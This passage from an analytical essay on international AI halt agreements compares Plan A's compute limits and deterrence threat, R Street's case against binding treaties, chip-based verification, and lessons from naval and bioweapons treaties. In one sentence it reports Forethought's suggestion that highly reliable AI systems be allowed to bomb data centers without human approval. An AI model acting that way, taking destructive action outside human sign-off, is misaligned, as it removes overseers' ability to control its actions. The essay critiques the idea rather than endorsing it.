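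The plan lets computing power grow while holding back better algorithms, which is why it needs this threat. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that total computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and 10,000-fold by 2040. If the deal collapsed in 2033 and the threat failed, AI would then improve itself about 25 times faster than without the deal, on Plan A's own assumptions. If the same happened in 2040, it would improve itself about 600 times faster. A long halt that eventually failed could therefore be worse than no halt.

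Forethought doubts that governments would carry out Plan A's threat. Under nuclear deterrence, each side holds back from attacking because the other would retaliate, but under Plan A, China would have to destroy American data centers knowing that it would lose its own. The economic damage would be immediate, and the attack might not help China win the race that followed. A government would accept this only if it were still convinced that a rapid race would be intolerably dangerous, and Forethought notes that presidents will change. It suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centers without human approval, which seems a large sacrifice to protect a deal from elections.

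China would also lose far more of its relative position than the United States by carrying out the threat. According to Forethought, the United States would have 35% of the world's computing power under Plan A in 2040 and China 20%. After mutual destruction, the shares would return to about 80% and 8%. China would still keep the algorithms it had gained during the deal.

### The case against signing anything

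Shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026, *AI Dialogue with China* advised American officials to talk but sign nothing. The paper, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, warned that binding limits would put a country that honors them at a disadvantage to one that doesn't.

The R Street Institute gives two examples of arms treaties that failed. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the main naval powers limited their battleships. By the time Japan announced its exit in 1934, the others had organized their fleets around limits that Japan would no longer observe. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built a huge weapons program. The institute thinks an AI agreement would be prone to both kinds of failure, because inspectors can't measure a model's abilities the way they could measure a ship's tonnage. It supports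 talks, voluntary norms and crisis channels, which don't require American companies to slow down.

Kimmel, a former diplomat, offers a partial reply. Kimmel concedes that Beijing has little incentive to give much up, benefits from slow negotiations and has enforced earlier promises poorly, but argues that the two countries can leave export controls to economic talks, accept that they will never agree on censorship, and still cooperate on dangers that threaten both. This is a good defense of cooperation, but R Street also favors talks, and neither expects treaties soon.

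Supporters of a halt have a better answer on measurement, because inspectors can count chips even if they can't measure a model's abilities. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with the Plan A author Daniel Kokotajlo, about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centers that governments could declare. Verification would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center.

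A limit on chips is an imperfect substitute for a limit on tonnage, though. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, a fixed limit would therefore allow models that once needed 27 times as much computing power as the limit permits. To prevent this, they would also ban some AI research, which is much harder to inspect than a data center. R Street's objection is therefore strongest against a long halt's restrictions on new algorithms.

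The naval example weakens the case for a halt agreement less than R Street suggests. The treaty limited the largest warships for about 14 years, and Japan had to give two years' notice before leaving, so its rivals had warning. Finke counts the treaty as a relative success. An AI agreement that lasted as long would span at least three US presidential terms, although a rival could probably train a dangerous model much faster than Japan could build a fleet.

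The Soviet biological weapons program is a more serious warning against relying on shared fear. Soviet leaders knew that the germs could also kill the people who made them. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, yet the program continued for years. The Soviet government apparently trusted its own scientists to contain the danger and thought the weapons were worth the risk. A government could make the same judgment about an AI model it was training in secret.
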